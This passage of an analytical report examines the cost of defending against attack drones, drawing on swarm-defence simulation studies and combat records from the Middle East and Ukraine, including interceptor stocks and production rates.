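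Their clearest example is a ground invasion. The front has ten points where the attacker might strike, and no more than one unit of force can usefully fight at any of them. An attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come and spreads its force evenly, while the attacker packs as many points as it can to the limit. If both sides have a total force of D units, where D is a whole number up to 5, the force that breaks through is:

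D × (1 − 2D ÷ 10)

With one unit each, 0.8 units break through. This rises to 1.2 with two or three units each, then falls to 0.8 with four and zero with five. At first, extra forces let the attacker overwhelm more of the weakly held points. Later, the defender has enough everywhere, and the attacker cannot concentrate further to compensate. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same rise and fall in a model of hackers and defenders searching for the same software flaws. They call the later stage "defensive saturation", meaning that the defender has covered all the gaps. In a massed drone attack, saturation means almost the opposite, that the attacker has overwhelmed the defense.

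They thought the conditions for this pattern were unlikely to hold for missile defence but might hold for defence against drone swarms. In the invasion model, the defender eventually catches up because the attacker can concentrate only so much force at one point. Missile attacks have no comparable limit, since an attacker can aim ever more missiles at one city. Drones fighting other drones over a small area might crowd each other enough to create such a limit.

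Long-range drones probably resemble the missile case more closely, because Russia can direct a whole night's launch at one city while Ukraine has to protect many. In the 40-target example, doubling both the 60 attackers and the defence's capacity leaves the leak rate at 40% and doubles the number of hits, so growth never starts to help the defender. An eventual defensive advantage is more plausible on a long front line full of short-range FPV drones, which is closer to the invasion model. But that model measures both sides' forces in equal units, so it doesn't show that the defender could afford the force needed to gain the advantage.

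### How many defending drones are enough

*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) simulates 50 to 100 drones attacking a valuable target and 30 to 400 defending drones that take off from the target to meet them. Each drone fires at the nearest enemy. The attackers steer around the defenders, while the defenders fly towards the centre of the attacking group. The simulations also vary the weapons' range and rate of fire.

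In one run with 40 identical drones on each side, the attackers slipped around the defenders, destroyed all of them in the chase that followed and then destroyed the target. Across all the runs, the outcome depended mainly on how the number of defenders compared with an "effective" number of attackers:

effective attackers ≈ 5 × e^(−1.8r) × attackers × (attackers' rate of fire ÷ defenders' rate of fire)^0.6

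Here r is the defenders' weapon range divided by the attackers', and the formula holds when r is above about 0.6. Clark and colleagues estimate that a defence needs about twice as many drones as there are effective attackers. That looks like a rough minimum, because at least a fifth of the attackers survive at that ratio on the curve they fitted to the results.

The formula can compare weapons of different quality. In the paper's example, a planner facing 50 attackers can buy either a defending drone with twice the attackers' rate of fire and two-thirds of their range, or one that equals them in both. By the formula, the planner needs about 99 of the fast-firing drones or 83 of the longer-ranged ones. The planner should therefore choose the longer-ranged drone unless it costs more than about 1.2 times as much as the fast-firing one. Clark and colleagues leave the two prices as symbols, so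 the study contains no cost data.

Below a critical weapon range, the formula no longer holds, and the attacking group behaves as if it were 10 to 100 times larger. This is probably because the attackers keep a set distance from the defenders, so defenders with a shorter reach rarely get an effective shot. The simulations did not vary that distance, so the threshold for other drones is unknown. It is still credible that adding weapons that cannot reach their targets does little good, and that a cost per kill calculated for slow targets would not reflect this problem.

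Two of the same researchers also worked on Walton, Kaminer and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control*, which shows how much the answer depends on the modelling. In this study, software calculated the flight paths that gave the protected target the best chance of surviving. The researchers set 50 attackers against 1 to 70 defenders and looked for the smallest number that made the target almost certain to survive. They did this with three ways of representing losses:

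| How the model treats a defender that is probably destroyed | Defenders needed if attackers have 10% more range | Defenders needed if defenders have 10% more range |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps repelling attackers at full strength | 21 | 21 |
| Its influence shrinks as its chance of survival falls | about 52 | 37 |
| Its influence ends when its chance of survival drops to 50% | about 65 | 30 |

The figure of 21 is an error, although it looks like a good result. Simulated attackers steer away from defenders, so the software learned to block them with defenders that had almost certainly been destroyed. Walton and colleagues call this "ghost herding". The figure also doesn't change when the range advantage switches sides, which is another sign that it is wrong.

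To check the other two methods, Walton and colleagues ran 200 random simulations of a fight between 2,066 attackers and 200 defenders, removing drones as they were destroyed. Both methods came close to the simulated results, while the faulty one greatly overstated the target's chance of survival. Matching a more careful simulation doesn't show that the methods would match a real battle, and the researchers warn against treating their counts as force requirements.

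The formula from Clark and colleagues supports that warning. For 50 attackers and equal rates of fire, it gives a required force of about 97 defenders when the attackers have 10% more range and about 69 when the defenders do. Both numbers are well above those of Walton and colleagues, whose defenders follow calculated paths instead of flying straight at the attacking group. The scenarios also differ in other ways, including how the drones choose targets. In both studies, a small change in range can alter the required force by dozens of drones, but neither study supports a particular force size.

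### Finding the attackers and dividing them up

The results so far assume that the defender knows where every attacker is. *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (Pandey and Muniraj, 2026) tested the defence without that knowledge. Ten attackers approached a protected zone guarded by six defenders that flew at least three times as fast. Six defenders were enough in principle, because each could intercept more than one attacker. Across 5,000 runs with perfect sensing, the defence intercepted 99.9% of the attackers. With noisy positions and missed detections, it intercepted 85.6%.

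An interception rate of 85.6% means that about 1.4 of every ten attackers reached the zone. If each interception were independent, the chance of stopping all ten would be 0.856¹⁰, or about 21%. Results were similar in smaller simulated tests with uncertain sensing, where the chance of no breach ranged from 7% to 31%, depending on the settings and the method of assigning defenders. For a target that a single hit would destroy, such as a large transformer, the chance of no breach is a more useful measure than the interception rate.

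Some of the differences between these tests may be noise. At one detection setting, the chance of no breach rose from 10% to 31% as the defenders got faster, then fell to 22% at the highest speed. Each figure comes from only 100 runs, and the margins of error for 31% and 22% overlap, though Pandey and Muniraj interpret such reversals as a real interaction between speed and the rest of the system. Assigning defenders badly had a clearer effect. Under normal conditions, a simple method that made each assignment without considering the whole group cut the chance of no breach from 23% to 7%.

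In the MIT Lincoln Laboratory report *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense*, Allen (2026) also studied how to assign defenders to attackers. He simulated 8 to 12 attackers and 10 to 16 defenders, with at least one defender for every attacker. The attackers flew at roughly 160 to 200 km/h, about the speed of a Shahed, and the defenders at 250 to 290 km/h. Each defender could intercept only one attacker. Allen counted a defence as successful only if it stopped every attacker.

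When each defender chased the nearest attacker, the defence stopped 80.2% of the evasive attackers but fully succeeded in only 14.6% of trials, because several defenders would chase the same drone and leave others alone. A method that spread the defenders across the attackers raised the success rate to 94.6%. Allen's method, which uses game theory to plan against an opponent that chooses its best response, reached 96.8%. Against attackers that did not manoeuvre, these two methods succeeded in 95.8% and 96.6% of trials, respectively.

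Allen ran both of the better methods on the same 500 random scenarios, which makes the comparison fairly precise. He puts the probability that his method is better at 99.9% against evasive attackers and 85.8% against the others. The gain against evasive attackers is small, about 11 extra successes in 500 trials, or 2 percentage points, while basic coordination adds 80 points. The simulated attackers never reacted to the defenders, and their evasive turns followed a fixed schedule. Game theory might help more against attackers that do react, but Allen didn't test this.

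The high success rates also depend on generous assumptions. The defenders always know every drone's position, communicate without limits and fly at a single altitude. The simulation can count an interception while the two drones are still up to about 100 metres apart, if they are closing slowly on the same line. Allen left out attackers that are faster than the defenders because his method of judging interceptions becomes unrealistic at high closing speeds. The study therefore has little bearing on the jet-powered Geran.

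In the trials above, the defenders were never outnumbered. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) simulated an attack with far more drones than the defence could engage at once, pitting four fixed weapons against 50 drones over an area 200 metres across. Sensors gave noisy positions and sometimes misjudged a drone's size or explosive power. Palmas used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, to decide which drone each weapon should engage next, and compared it with a hand-written rule based on explosive power, distance and the value of the places at risk.

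Over 500 simulated attacks, the learned method allowed an average of 40.7% of the maximum possible damage, compared with 52.1% for the rule. This reduction of about 22% is large for a change in software alone, but better choices could not make up for having only four weapons. A better rule might have narrowed the gap, but the only other method Palmas tested was choosing targets at random. The attackers followed fixed paths and did not adapt to the defence.

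### Prices, stocks, decoys and harm

None of the five studies uses actual prices, but prices can be added. Fifty attacking drones at $35,000 each cost $1.75 million. If the defender needs 30 drones to stop them, as in one of the more credible results from Walton and colleagues, it can pay up to about $58,000 per drone and still spend less than the attacker. If it needs 65, the limit falls to about $27,000. A $4,000 interceptor drone is well below both limits, but it destroys itself on its first target. The simulated defenders carry weapons that can fire repeatedly and would surely cost more.

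The studies also treat each attack as a separate event, with no losses carried over from earlier ones, so none can show how long a defence would last against repeated attacks. Allen's defenders are used up during an attack, but every trial begins with a full supply. Palmas's weapons recharge in half a second and have unlimited ammunition.

Decoys are missing too, and Palmas lists them as future work. In the 40-target example, if an attacker added 30 unarmed decoys to 30 armed drones and the defence could not tell them apart, it would engage 40 of the 60 at random. On average, 20 of those would be armed, and the defence would destroy 18 of them. Twelve armed drones would get through, compared with three without decoys.

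The simulations also leave out collateral cost. They do not model falling wreckage, where missed shots land, or jamming that could disable friendly equipment. In the study by Pandey and Muniraj, interceptions took place on average about 5 distance units outside a protected zone with a radius of 10. Wreckage falling that close could land on the site itself, but the simulation counts each interception as a complete success.

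## Combat records from Iraq, Syria, the Red Sea and the Gulf

Combat records replace some of the assumptions used in simulations with actual counts, but armed forces rarely disclose which weapon destroyed which drone. Most cost-exchange ratios for the Middle East therefore combine an official number of interceptions with an analyst's estimate of the cost per interception.

### Small drones in Iraq and Syria, 2016 to 2018

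The Islamic State used shop-bought quadcopters against the troops fighting to retake the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2016 and 2017. The quadcopters cost roughly $1,000 each and dropped small grenades. General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command, said in May 2017 that the Iraqi advance had nearly stopped on a day when 70 drones flew, 12 of them at once. Coalition jets controlled the sky at higher altitudes, but the troops on the ground could only shoot back at the drones with small arms.

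Rifle ammunition costs almost nothing, so the cost-exchange ratio in Mosul was probably well below 1 even on days when the defence was failing. Thomas was describing the worst day and gave no casualty figures. The Islamic State claimed in its propaganda that its drones had killed or wounded 39 soldiers in one week in early 2017.

In March 2017, General David Perkins, who ran the US Army's training command, said that an ally, which he did not name, had used a Patriot missile worth about $3 million to shoot down a quadcopter that cost $200 online. The cost ratio was about 15,000 to 1.

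In January 2018, 13 home-made drones attacked Russia's Khmeimim air base and its naval base at Tartus, on the Syrian coast. They carried small bombs and followed stored satellite coordinates, so they needed no pilot. Russia's defence ministry said that Pantsir vehicles, which carry guns and short-range missiles, shot down seven, and that electronic warfare units took control of the other six. Three of those six landed intact and three exploded on impact. The ministry reported no casualties or damage.

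The ministry is the only source for this result and gave no costs. It also had a reason to praise the Pantsir, which Russia exports. But the account is plausible, because the drones relied on satellite signals and had no protection against interference, which made them about as easy a target for electronic warfare as a long-range drone can be. The attack is weak evidence of how well electronic warfare would work against the Gerans that Russia now flies with interference-cancelling antennas.

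### American bases, 2023 and 2024

After the war in Gaza began in October 2023, Iranian-backed militias attacked American troops in Iraq and Syria with drones, rockets and missiles. The Pentagon counted about 165 attacks by the end of January 2024. It counted attacks rather than drones, and it did not publish what the defenders fired, so outsiders cannot calculate a cost-exchange ratio for the campaign.

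The Army's Coyote, a small interceptor built to destroy drones, has a range of about nine miles, according to Oman Observer's *How Iran's low-tech drones have cost the US*. *Iran war's new defence lesson* (Stephen N R, 2026) cites a price estimate of $126,500 from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Firing one Coyote at a $35,000 drone gives a cost-exchange ratio of about 3.6, which still favours the attacker but is far better for the defender than the ratio of 29 for a $1 million missile.

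Most of the attacks did little harm. But on 28 January 2024, a drone hit the living quarters at Tower 22, an American outpost in north-eastern Jordan, killing three soldiers and injuring more than 40. Officials first said the defenders had mistaken it for an American drone returning to base. Two days later the Washington Post reported an early assessment that the drone had probably flown too low for the base to detect it. The base had jamming equipment but no weapon that could shoot down a drone. The FBI examined the wreckage and identified an Iranian company's navigation system, which led to criminal charges against two men in December 2024.

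On either explanation, the price of interceptors played no part in the failure. The outpost needed better detection and air-defense weapons, which are fixed costs at every small base. A cost-exchange ratio calculated from successful interceptions leaves out Tower 22.

### The Red Sea

The Houthis began attacking ships in the Red Sea in November 2023. Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commanded the US Navy's surface forces, said in January 2025 that Navy ships had fired 120 Standard Missile-2s, 80 of the more expensive Standard Missile-6s, 20 other missiles and 160 rounds from their main guns. Carlos Del Toro, then Navy Secretary, had put the cost of the munitions at nearly $1 billion by April 2024. He did not separate the shots at drones from those at anti-ship missiles, which are much more dangerous.

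A $2.1 million missile, the figure in an opinion article in The Jerusalem Post, costs about 1,050 times as much as a Houthi drone at the familiar price of $2,000. But in May 2026 Admiral Cooper spoke of "$35,000 drones" in the fight against the Houthis, according to the Washington Examiner's *US has 'flipped the cost curve' in countering Iranian drones* (2026). At that price, the missile costs 60 times as much as the drone. The Houthis flew several types of drone, so each price may be right for some of them, but $2,000 is probably too low for the long-range models that threatened ships far from the coast.

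Both figures heavily favour the attacker, but as Rumbaugh argued, the commander's alternative was often to lose a ship. No Houthi weapon is known to have struck an American warship. The Houthis had sunk four merchant ships by July 2025, mostly with missiles and explosive boats, and traffic through the Suez Canal fell by roughly half in 2024 as shipping companies sent their vessels around Africa. The Navy protected itself and many nearby ships at great expense, but it did not make the route safe enough for most of its former users.

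### Iran's attacks on Israel

On the night of 13 April 2024, Iran launched about 170 drones, more than 30 cruise missiles and more than 120 ballistic missiles at Israel, by the Israeli military's count. Israel claimed that it and its allies stopped 99% of them. It said that none of the drones or cruise missiles reached Israeli territory, and that a few ballistic missiles hit an air base and did minor damage. US Central Command said American forces destroyed more than 80 of the drones.

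Reem Aminoach, a retired Israeli brigadier general who had worked on the military's budget, estimated that the night cost Israel 4 to 5 billion shekels, or about $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion. If Iran's ballistic missiles cost $1 million to $2 million each, the whole attack cost perhaps $150 million to $270 million, and Israel spent about 4 to 9 times as much as Iran. The drones account for about $6 million of the attack's cost. Aminoach's estimate excludes what the United States, Britain, France and Jordan spent.

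Defending against the drones still used up scarce weapons. An American F-15E crew later told CNN that they had fired all of their air-to-air missiles, then tried and failed to destroy a drone with a bomb and the gun. The United States was not short of money or missiles, but the aircraft had no missiles left.

During the twelve-day war of June 2025, Israel's military counted about 550 Iranian ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones, and said that more than 99% of the drones failed to get through. The ballistic missiles killed nearly all of the 28 people who died in Israel. *Burn Rate*, published by JINSA, a Washington group that promotes American military ties with Israel, estimates that Iran spent $1.1 billion to $6.6 billion on missile strikes and that Israeli and American interceptors cost $1.48 billion to $1.58 billion. The interceptors therefore cost between 0.22 and 1.4 times as much as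 the missile strikes, a range too wide to show which side spent more. Almost all of the uncertainty is in Iran's costs.

JINSA concludes that the war was probably more expensive for Iran, and that the gap widens when costs are compared with GDP per person. That adjustment is reasonable for components that Iran buys abroad, but for missiles made at home it may count low wages twice, because they lower both Iran's GDP per person and the cost of building the missiles. The figures cover missile strikes, so none of this applies to the drones.

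### The Gulf states in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran responded with drones and missiles against Israel, American bases and the Gulf states until a ceasefire took effect on 8 April. Cooper (2026) reported in *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper before the House Committee on Armed Services* that American, Israeli and Arab defences had intercepted over 6,000 attack drones and more than 1,500 ballistic missiles. He gave no total for launches, so the share that got through can't be calculated from his figures.

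CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* used official figures to estimate that 66% of the drones detected in the region from 1 to 8 March were aimed at the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It counted 1,206 drones and missiles on 1 March and between 190 and 392 a day for the rest of the week. CSIS interprets this as an opening shock followed by a steady effort to wear the defenders down. The actual drop was probably smaller, because the UAE's total for the week began on 28 February and CSIS seems to have counted the first two days as one.

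At the ceasefire the UAE's defence ministry said that it had "engaged" 537 ballistic missiles, 26 cruise missiles and 2,256 drones, as the Emirati newspaper Aletihad (2026) reported. To engage a drone is to fire at it, which is not the same as destroying it. The ministry had published a fuller breakdown earlier in the war, and Aletihad carried its figures up to 9 March:

| Weapon | Detected | Destroyed | Fell into the sea | Came down in the UAE |
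|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles | 253 | 233 | 18 | 2 |
| Cruise missiles | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Drones | 1,440 | 1,359 | – | 81 |

By this count, 5.6% of the drones came down in the country, compared with 0.8% of the ballistic missiles. The cheapest weapon therefore got through about seven times as often as the most expensive. This is partly because a low-flying drone stays below a ground radar's horizon until it is close. The defenders may also have chosen to use fewer interceptors on drones. In Breaking Defense's *UAE fights off outsized share of Iranian attacks* (2026), Andreas Krieg of King's College London said the Gulf states seemed to be rationing interceptors and saving them for ballistic missiles. He also said Iran had hit some of the early-warning radars at the start.

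The ministry stopped publishing this breakdown after about ten days. Brian Carter of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, thought it wanted to hide from Iran how many interceptors it was using. Jean-Loup Samaan, a researcher in Singapore, suspected that stocks were running low in most Gulf states. Both could be true. There is no public leak rate for the last four weeks before the ceasefire. *The UAE's First Sustained Air Defense Stress Test*, a Tel Aviv University study by Fainberg and Fadlon, reports interception rates "consistently above 95%" and describes all 2,256 drones as intercepted. The ministry's figures to 9 March give 94.4% for drones, and no rate can be calculated from its later totals. The study does warn that wartime censorship makes the figures hard to verify.

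Even at a low leak rate, drones did serious harm. Janes reported that 21 drones had hit civilian targets in the UAE by 1 March, killing three foreign workers and injuring 58 people. On the same day a drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait, nearly half of the 13 Americans who died in the campaign. Kuwaiti air defences also shot down three American F-15Es by mistake. JINSA's *More Than 90% of Iranian Missiles Intercepted* found that Iran's cheapest weapons were proving the most disruptive.

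The fullest accounting of costs, CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?*, covers only American spending. It estimates that the war cost the Pentagon about $40 billion, including $26.1 billion for munitions, both for attacking Iran and for defence. Neither side publishes who shot down what, so CSIS assumed that American forces stopped 40 to 60% of the incoming drones and missiles and fired a second interceptor only after a miss.

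CSIS also estimates that the weapons that got through did $4.0 billion to $9.4 billion of damage to American bases. It examined satellite images of 122 damaged structures and scaled up the result because the Washington Post had found 228. The true figure is probably higher, since damage inside a building may not be visible from above.

These numbers allow a crude version of the damage-averted test. CSIS says that the coalition stopped up to 90% of the weapons aimed at the bases. If the intercepted weapons would have done as much damage on average as those that got through, the defence averted $36 billion to $85 billion of damage at that rate, more than the whole munitions bill. At an interception rate of 80%, the range would be $16 billion to $38 billion. The assumption overstates the damage averted, because Iran would have hit some buildings twice and might have stopped once it had destroyed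 the most valuable ones. But even a much smaller figure would justify spending a lot on interceptors, and these estimates leave out the lives saved.

American and Iranian forces were fighting again by July, despite the April ceasefire. *Live updates* (Vasundharadevi, Hilotin and Borbon, 2026) reported Iranian attacks on Bahrain and Kuwait in mid-November. Nobody has published an account of these later months comparable to the one for February to April.

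### The estimate of $20 to $28 per Iranian dollar

The most widely quoted ratio of the war comes from Kelly Grieco, an air power specialist at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. She wrote in a thread on X that the UAE had spent roughly $20 to $28 shooting down drones for every dollar Iran spent on them. Semafor quoted the ratio in a single sentence on 2 March, and Middle East Eye's *Iranian drones cost a fraction of air defences* added the price of the drones and Grieco's totals. Outside the Beltway's *The Logistics of Massive Air Defense* reproduces the thread with its calculations.

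Grieco used the UAE's own count for the first two days, when its defences destroyed 506 of 541 drones. She priced the drones at $20,000 to $50,000 each, so Iran spent about $11 million to $27 million. She assumed each kill cost the UAE $500,000 to $1.5 million, for a total of $253 million to $759 million.

Dividing the low total for interceptions by the low total for drones gives about 23, and dividing the high totals gives 28, so "roughly $20-28" fairly summarizes those two pairings. But cheaper drones are not necessarily cheaper to intercept. If the drones cost $50,000 and the interceptions $500,000, the ratio is about 9. If the drones cost $20,000 and the interceptions $1.5 million, it is about 70. The published range is therefore much too narrow, since the inputs support anything from 9 to 70.

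Grieco's ratio depends most on the cost per kill, which is an assumption because the UAE has not said what it fired at the drones. The assumed range is about right for air-to-air missiles, which Krieg thought the Gulf states preferred to use against drones. Fainberg and Fadlon report that F-16 and Mirage fighters and Apache helicopters hunted drones, and the UAE also has Pantsirs. An Apache can fire its cannon for a tiny fraction of the price of a missile. If gunfire accounted for half of the kills, Grieco's ratio would fall by about half.

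The Ukrainian news site Hvylya, citing the Financial Times, reports a lower estimate from Grieco, that the UAE spent "at least 10 times" as much as Iran when it used medium-range systems such as NASAMS. This is consistent with the bottom of the wider range. If an Iranian Shahed costs as little as $7,000, as Phenomenal World suggested, the ratio for the same kills would be 67 to 200.

She also calculated a ratio for the whole attack. She assumed that the UAE fired two Patriots, at $4 million to $5 million each, for every ballistic missile it destroyed, which comes to $1.2 billion to $1.52 billion. She concluded that, with the drones included, the UAE had spent 5 to 10 times as much as Iran. So most of the money went on stopping ballistic missiles, although the ratio was worse for the drones. Neither ratio includes radars, crews or flying hours, or the damage that the defence prevented.

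The sentence that news outlets repeated therefore describes two days in one country, at an assumed cost per kill. It is still correct that the exchange favoured Iran, because this holds for every combination of Grieco's inputs. The UAE would have needed an average cost per kill below about $53,000 to match even the highest price she used for a drone.

### Has the United States "flipped the cost curve"?

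Admiral Cooper told the Senate Armed Services Committee on 14 May 2026 that "we have flipped the cost curve in many ways". The Washington Examiner's report of the hearing gives two reasons. First, the United States was sending its own cheap one-way attack drones against Iran, which forced Iran to use more expensive weapons to stop them. Second, Iranian drones had become more sophisticated, with jet engines and better sensors, so the United States was no longer using "high-value defenses to shoot down cheap targets". Janes also tied the claim to the American attack drones.

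Neither reason shows that the United States was stopping drones more cheaply. The first concerns attacks in which Iran is the defender. When both sides have cheap drones, one would expect each to win the cost exchange when it attacks and lose it when it defends. As for the second, a more expensive Iranian drone does lower the ratio, but a faster drone is also harder to stop. Cooper did not say what each interception cost.

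His written statement to the House committee five days later was more cautious. He wrote that the American drones were beginning "to flip the risk-reward curve" and that their cost per effect was about a tenth that of the weapons the United States had traditionally used for such missions. This is plausible, since a LUCAS drone costs $35,000 and CSIS prices a Tomahawk cruise missile at $2.6 million, though the Tomahawk has a much heavier warhead. He also mentioned new countermeasures against drones at "key locations", but did not say what they were or how many drones they stopped.

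Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) summarises a November announcement by the Pentagon that it had sent more than 24,000 counter-drone systems to the region during the year. The $782 million package also included over 1,300 attack drones and more than 100 uncrewed boats and submarines. The Pentagon said that cheap weapons like these were "flipping the battlefield cost-exchange ratio" in America's favour.

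If the attack drones cost $35,000 each, at most about $737 million remains for the counter-drone systems, or about $31,000 each on average. If every system were an interceptor that destroyed one $35,000 drone, the cost-exchange ratio would be about 0.9. But the Pentagon did not say how many were interceptors and how many were jammers, sensors or other equipment, how many the troops had used, or what they had shot down. The announcement is good evidence that the United States has bought cheaper defences in quantity, which it had not done when the war began. Whether those defences now stop most Iranian drones is unknown.

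### Missile use and yearly production

The Patriot and THAAD figures below mostly reflect defense against ballistic missiles, but they matter for drones because the same defenders have to stop both. THAAD is an American system that destroys ballistic missiles at higher altitudes than Patriot can. The size of the American interceptor stock is secret, so CSIS estimates it from budget documents, delivery schedules and press reports, and other outlets generally repeat those estimates.

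According to Small Wars Journal, CSIS estimated in April that the United States had 2,330 PAC-3 MSE missiles before the war and used 1,060 to 1,430 of them in 39 days. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported from a later CSIS analysis that 759 to 827 were left by late July, which implies that the United States had used about 1,500 to 1,570. Army Times (2026) reports the same analysis as a 65% reduction and notes that the Pentagon has not confirmed it.

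The THAAD figures are less certain. Stars and Stripes reports 234 to 278 interceptors left in July, down from 452 before the war, so the United States had used 174 to 218. But CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* had put the stock at 534 before the war of June 2025, in which the United States reportedly fired more than 150. That would have left fewer than 384 for 2026, about 70 below the reported 452. Deliveries that CSIS had not known about probably explain some of the gap, since newer budget documents show interceptors arriving earlier than the old schedules did. The gap is large compared with CSIS's estimate of 174 to 218 fired.

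Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* puts annual production at about 650 PAC-3 MSEs, half of which go to the United States, and 96 THAAD interceptors. Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* reports that Ukraine used about 700 PAC-3s in the four winter months of 2025–26, while Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, produced about 600 in a year. The article doesn't give a source for the 700 figure.

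| Missiles used | Number | Production per year | Years of production used |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-3, Ukraine, four winter months | about 700 | about 600 | 1.2 |
| PAC-3 MSE, United States, February to July 2026 | about 1,500 to 1,570 | 650 | 2.3 to 2.4 |
| THAAD, United States, February to July 2026 | 174 to 218 | 96 | 1.8 to 2.3 |

The years in the last column assume that every missile produced goes to the country that fired them. With the half share that Park reports, the United States would need nearly five years at the current production rate to replace its Patriots. If Ukraine kept up its winter rate of use for a full year, it would need 2,100 missiles, three and a half times what the factory made. That figure doesn't measure the cost of stopping drones, since Ukraine would normally save PAC-3s for ballistic missiles.

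The Gulf states' stocks are even harder to estimate. JINSA estimated that Bahrain had used 87% of its Patriot missiles, the UAE and Kuwait about 75%, and Qatar 40%, according to the Jerusalem Post. An earlier estimate, in a report by the Russian think tank PIR Center (2026), was that the UAE had fired around 200 missiles, or 20 to 40% of its stock, to stop 186 targets. The estimates cover different dates and probably also differ in the number of shots per target. At two shots per target, the UAE would have used 372 missiles rather than 200.

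The UAE's purchases suggest that it couldn't have fired two Patriots at every ballistic missile for long. Fainberg and Fadlon list orders for 512 PAC-3s in 2017 and 2019, on top of an earlier batch of unknown size. Firing two at each of the 537 ballistic missiles it engaged would have taken 1,074. Its THAAD and South Korean Cheongung batteries must have handled a large share of the targets, or its crews fired single shots, or the United States sent more missiles during the war. In March, Washington approved an emergency sale of $8.46 billion in defence equipment to the UAE, including THAAD and air-to-air missiles.

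### Why stocks can run out before money

Replacing 1,500 Patriot missiles at $3.9 million each would cost about $5.9 billion, or 0.4% of the $1.5 trillion defence budget that the Trump administration has requested for 2027. The United States can afford this, and Congress has supported the spending. Park concludes that the problem now is time rather than money.

After Congress provides the money, the Pentagon takes several months to negotiate a contract with the manufacturer, which then needs years to deliver the first missile and up to a year more to complete the order. For one cruise missile in the 2027 budget, Park counts 6 months to sign the contract, 36 more to the first delivery and another 11 to the last, or nearly four and a half years in all. The 3,203 Patriot missiles in the same budget should start to arrive in May 2029. Mark Cancian of CSIS told the BBC in July 2026 that the missiles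 then arriving "were funded in 2023".

The United States bought an average of 225 Patriot missiles a year over the past decade, so Lockheed Martin had little reason to hire workers or sign up suppliers to make thousands. The company now intends to reach 2,000 a year, and the Army has awarded it a contract worth up to $58.6 billion for production through 2032. That will help in a later war, but in the meantime 17 other countries use the same missile, and allies have ordered nearly 1,900 of the newest version since 2020. If the United States keeps more of the output for itself, Ukraine or the Gulf states will wait longer.

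If the UAE used two Patriot interceptors per ballistic missile, as Grieco assumes, it fired 304 of them in two days, while the factory makes fewer than two a day. No realistic increase in production could match that rate, so a defender has to fight mainly with the interceptors it owned on the first day. Its spending before the war determines how long it can hold out, because extra spending during the war has almost no effect for years.

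Cheap drones make the shortage worse. A defender that saves its Patriots for ballistic missiles, as the Gulf states seem to have done, needs another defense against drones, and stocks of air-to-air missiles are also limited. CSIS expects that low stocks could force the United States to protect only against the most dangerous threats and accept more risk from the rest.

Cheap interceptors ease the shortage as well as the expense. Stephen N R reports that factories linked to Powerus, an American company that adapted a Ukrainian design, make about 3,000 interceptors a month at about $5,000 each, and that the company wants to reach 15,000 a month by mid-2027. The current rate is already 55 times the production rate of PAC-3 MSEs. These interceptors can't stop ballistic missiles, but they can replace Patriots against drones. The Gulf states had few such weapons when the war began, and in March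 Ukraine sent 201 advisers to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar to help them defend against drones.

Attackers can also run short of weapons. CSIS estimates that Iran's attacks fell by 80 to 90% after about the first five days of fighting, as American and Israeli aircraft destroyed launchers and storage sites. Cooper claimed in May that the campaign had damaged or destroyed over 85% of Iran's missile, drone and naval industry and that Iran could not replace its losses in the near term. Iran's attacks in November show that it still had drones or was making new ones, though Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* found that it was launching at a lower rate in July than before the ceasefire. Destroying drones on the ground therefore gave the defenders time, but it required a much larger war than air defence alone would have.

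## Combat records from Ukraine

Ukraine's air force publishes daily counts of the drones Russia launched and the drones the defence stopped. Analysts can use these counts to track the share of drones that get through each month. The counts rarely show which weapon stopped which drone, so any estimate of the cost of each exchange still depends on prices and claimed success rates.

### The CSIS study of 2022 to 2024

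The CSIS study of Russia's drone strikes uses figures that Petro Ivaniuk compiled from the air force's social media posts. Russia launched more than 14,700 one-way attack drones between 28 September 2022 and 28 December 2024, with more in the last four months than in the previous 23. About 90% of them never reached their targets, and the study uses that rate to estimate a cost of roughly $350,000 per target struck.

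By that measure, the Shahed was Russia's cheapest long-range weapon. The best of the missiles was probably the Kh-22, an air-launched cruise missile that got through 94.6% of the time but cost about $1 million per target. The Kh-22 was cheaper per kilogram delivered, at about $1,000 compared with $7,000 for the Shahed, because it carries about 1,000 kg and the Shahed about 50 kg. Cost per target is the better measure for a campaign against transformers and fuel tanks, because 50 kg is enough to wreck one.

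CSIS did not calculate a cost-exchange ratio because the data did not show how many drones each method of defence stopped. It thought the ratio would clearly favour Russia if Ukraine relied on expensive missiles, but Ukraine also used heavy machine guns and spoofed the drones' satellite navigation. Cost per target struck can be calculated without knowing what stopped each drone, since it needs only the drone's price and the share of drones that get through. It leaves out everything Ukraine spent, so it cannot show whether Ukraine could afford the defence.

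The study estimates one exchange, in which the defender loses over $600,000 each time it fires a $1 million NASAMS missile at a drone. CSIS seems to have subtracted Russia's $350,000 cost per target hit from the missile's price, instead of the drone's $35,000 price. That is reasonable if the drone would otherwise have hit something, because Russia would have to spend about $350,000 to hit another target.

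The interception rate also varied widely around the 90% average. In its history of the Geran, CSIS reports that the rate rose from 77% in February 2024 to 97% that May. At $35,000 per drone, this raised Russia's cost per hit from about $152,000 to nearly $1.2 million. Ukraine's defences may not account for the whole rise, since an apparent Russian technical report, which a Ukrainian analyst shared on Telegram, attributed it to a design flaw in the drones' new anti-jamming antenna.

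### Guns and jamming

Ukraine's early defense against Shahed drones combined mobile gun teams with electronic warfare. Acoustic sensors helped find the drones by the distinctive sound of their piston engines, and crews could follow the targets on a tablet.

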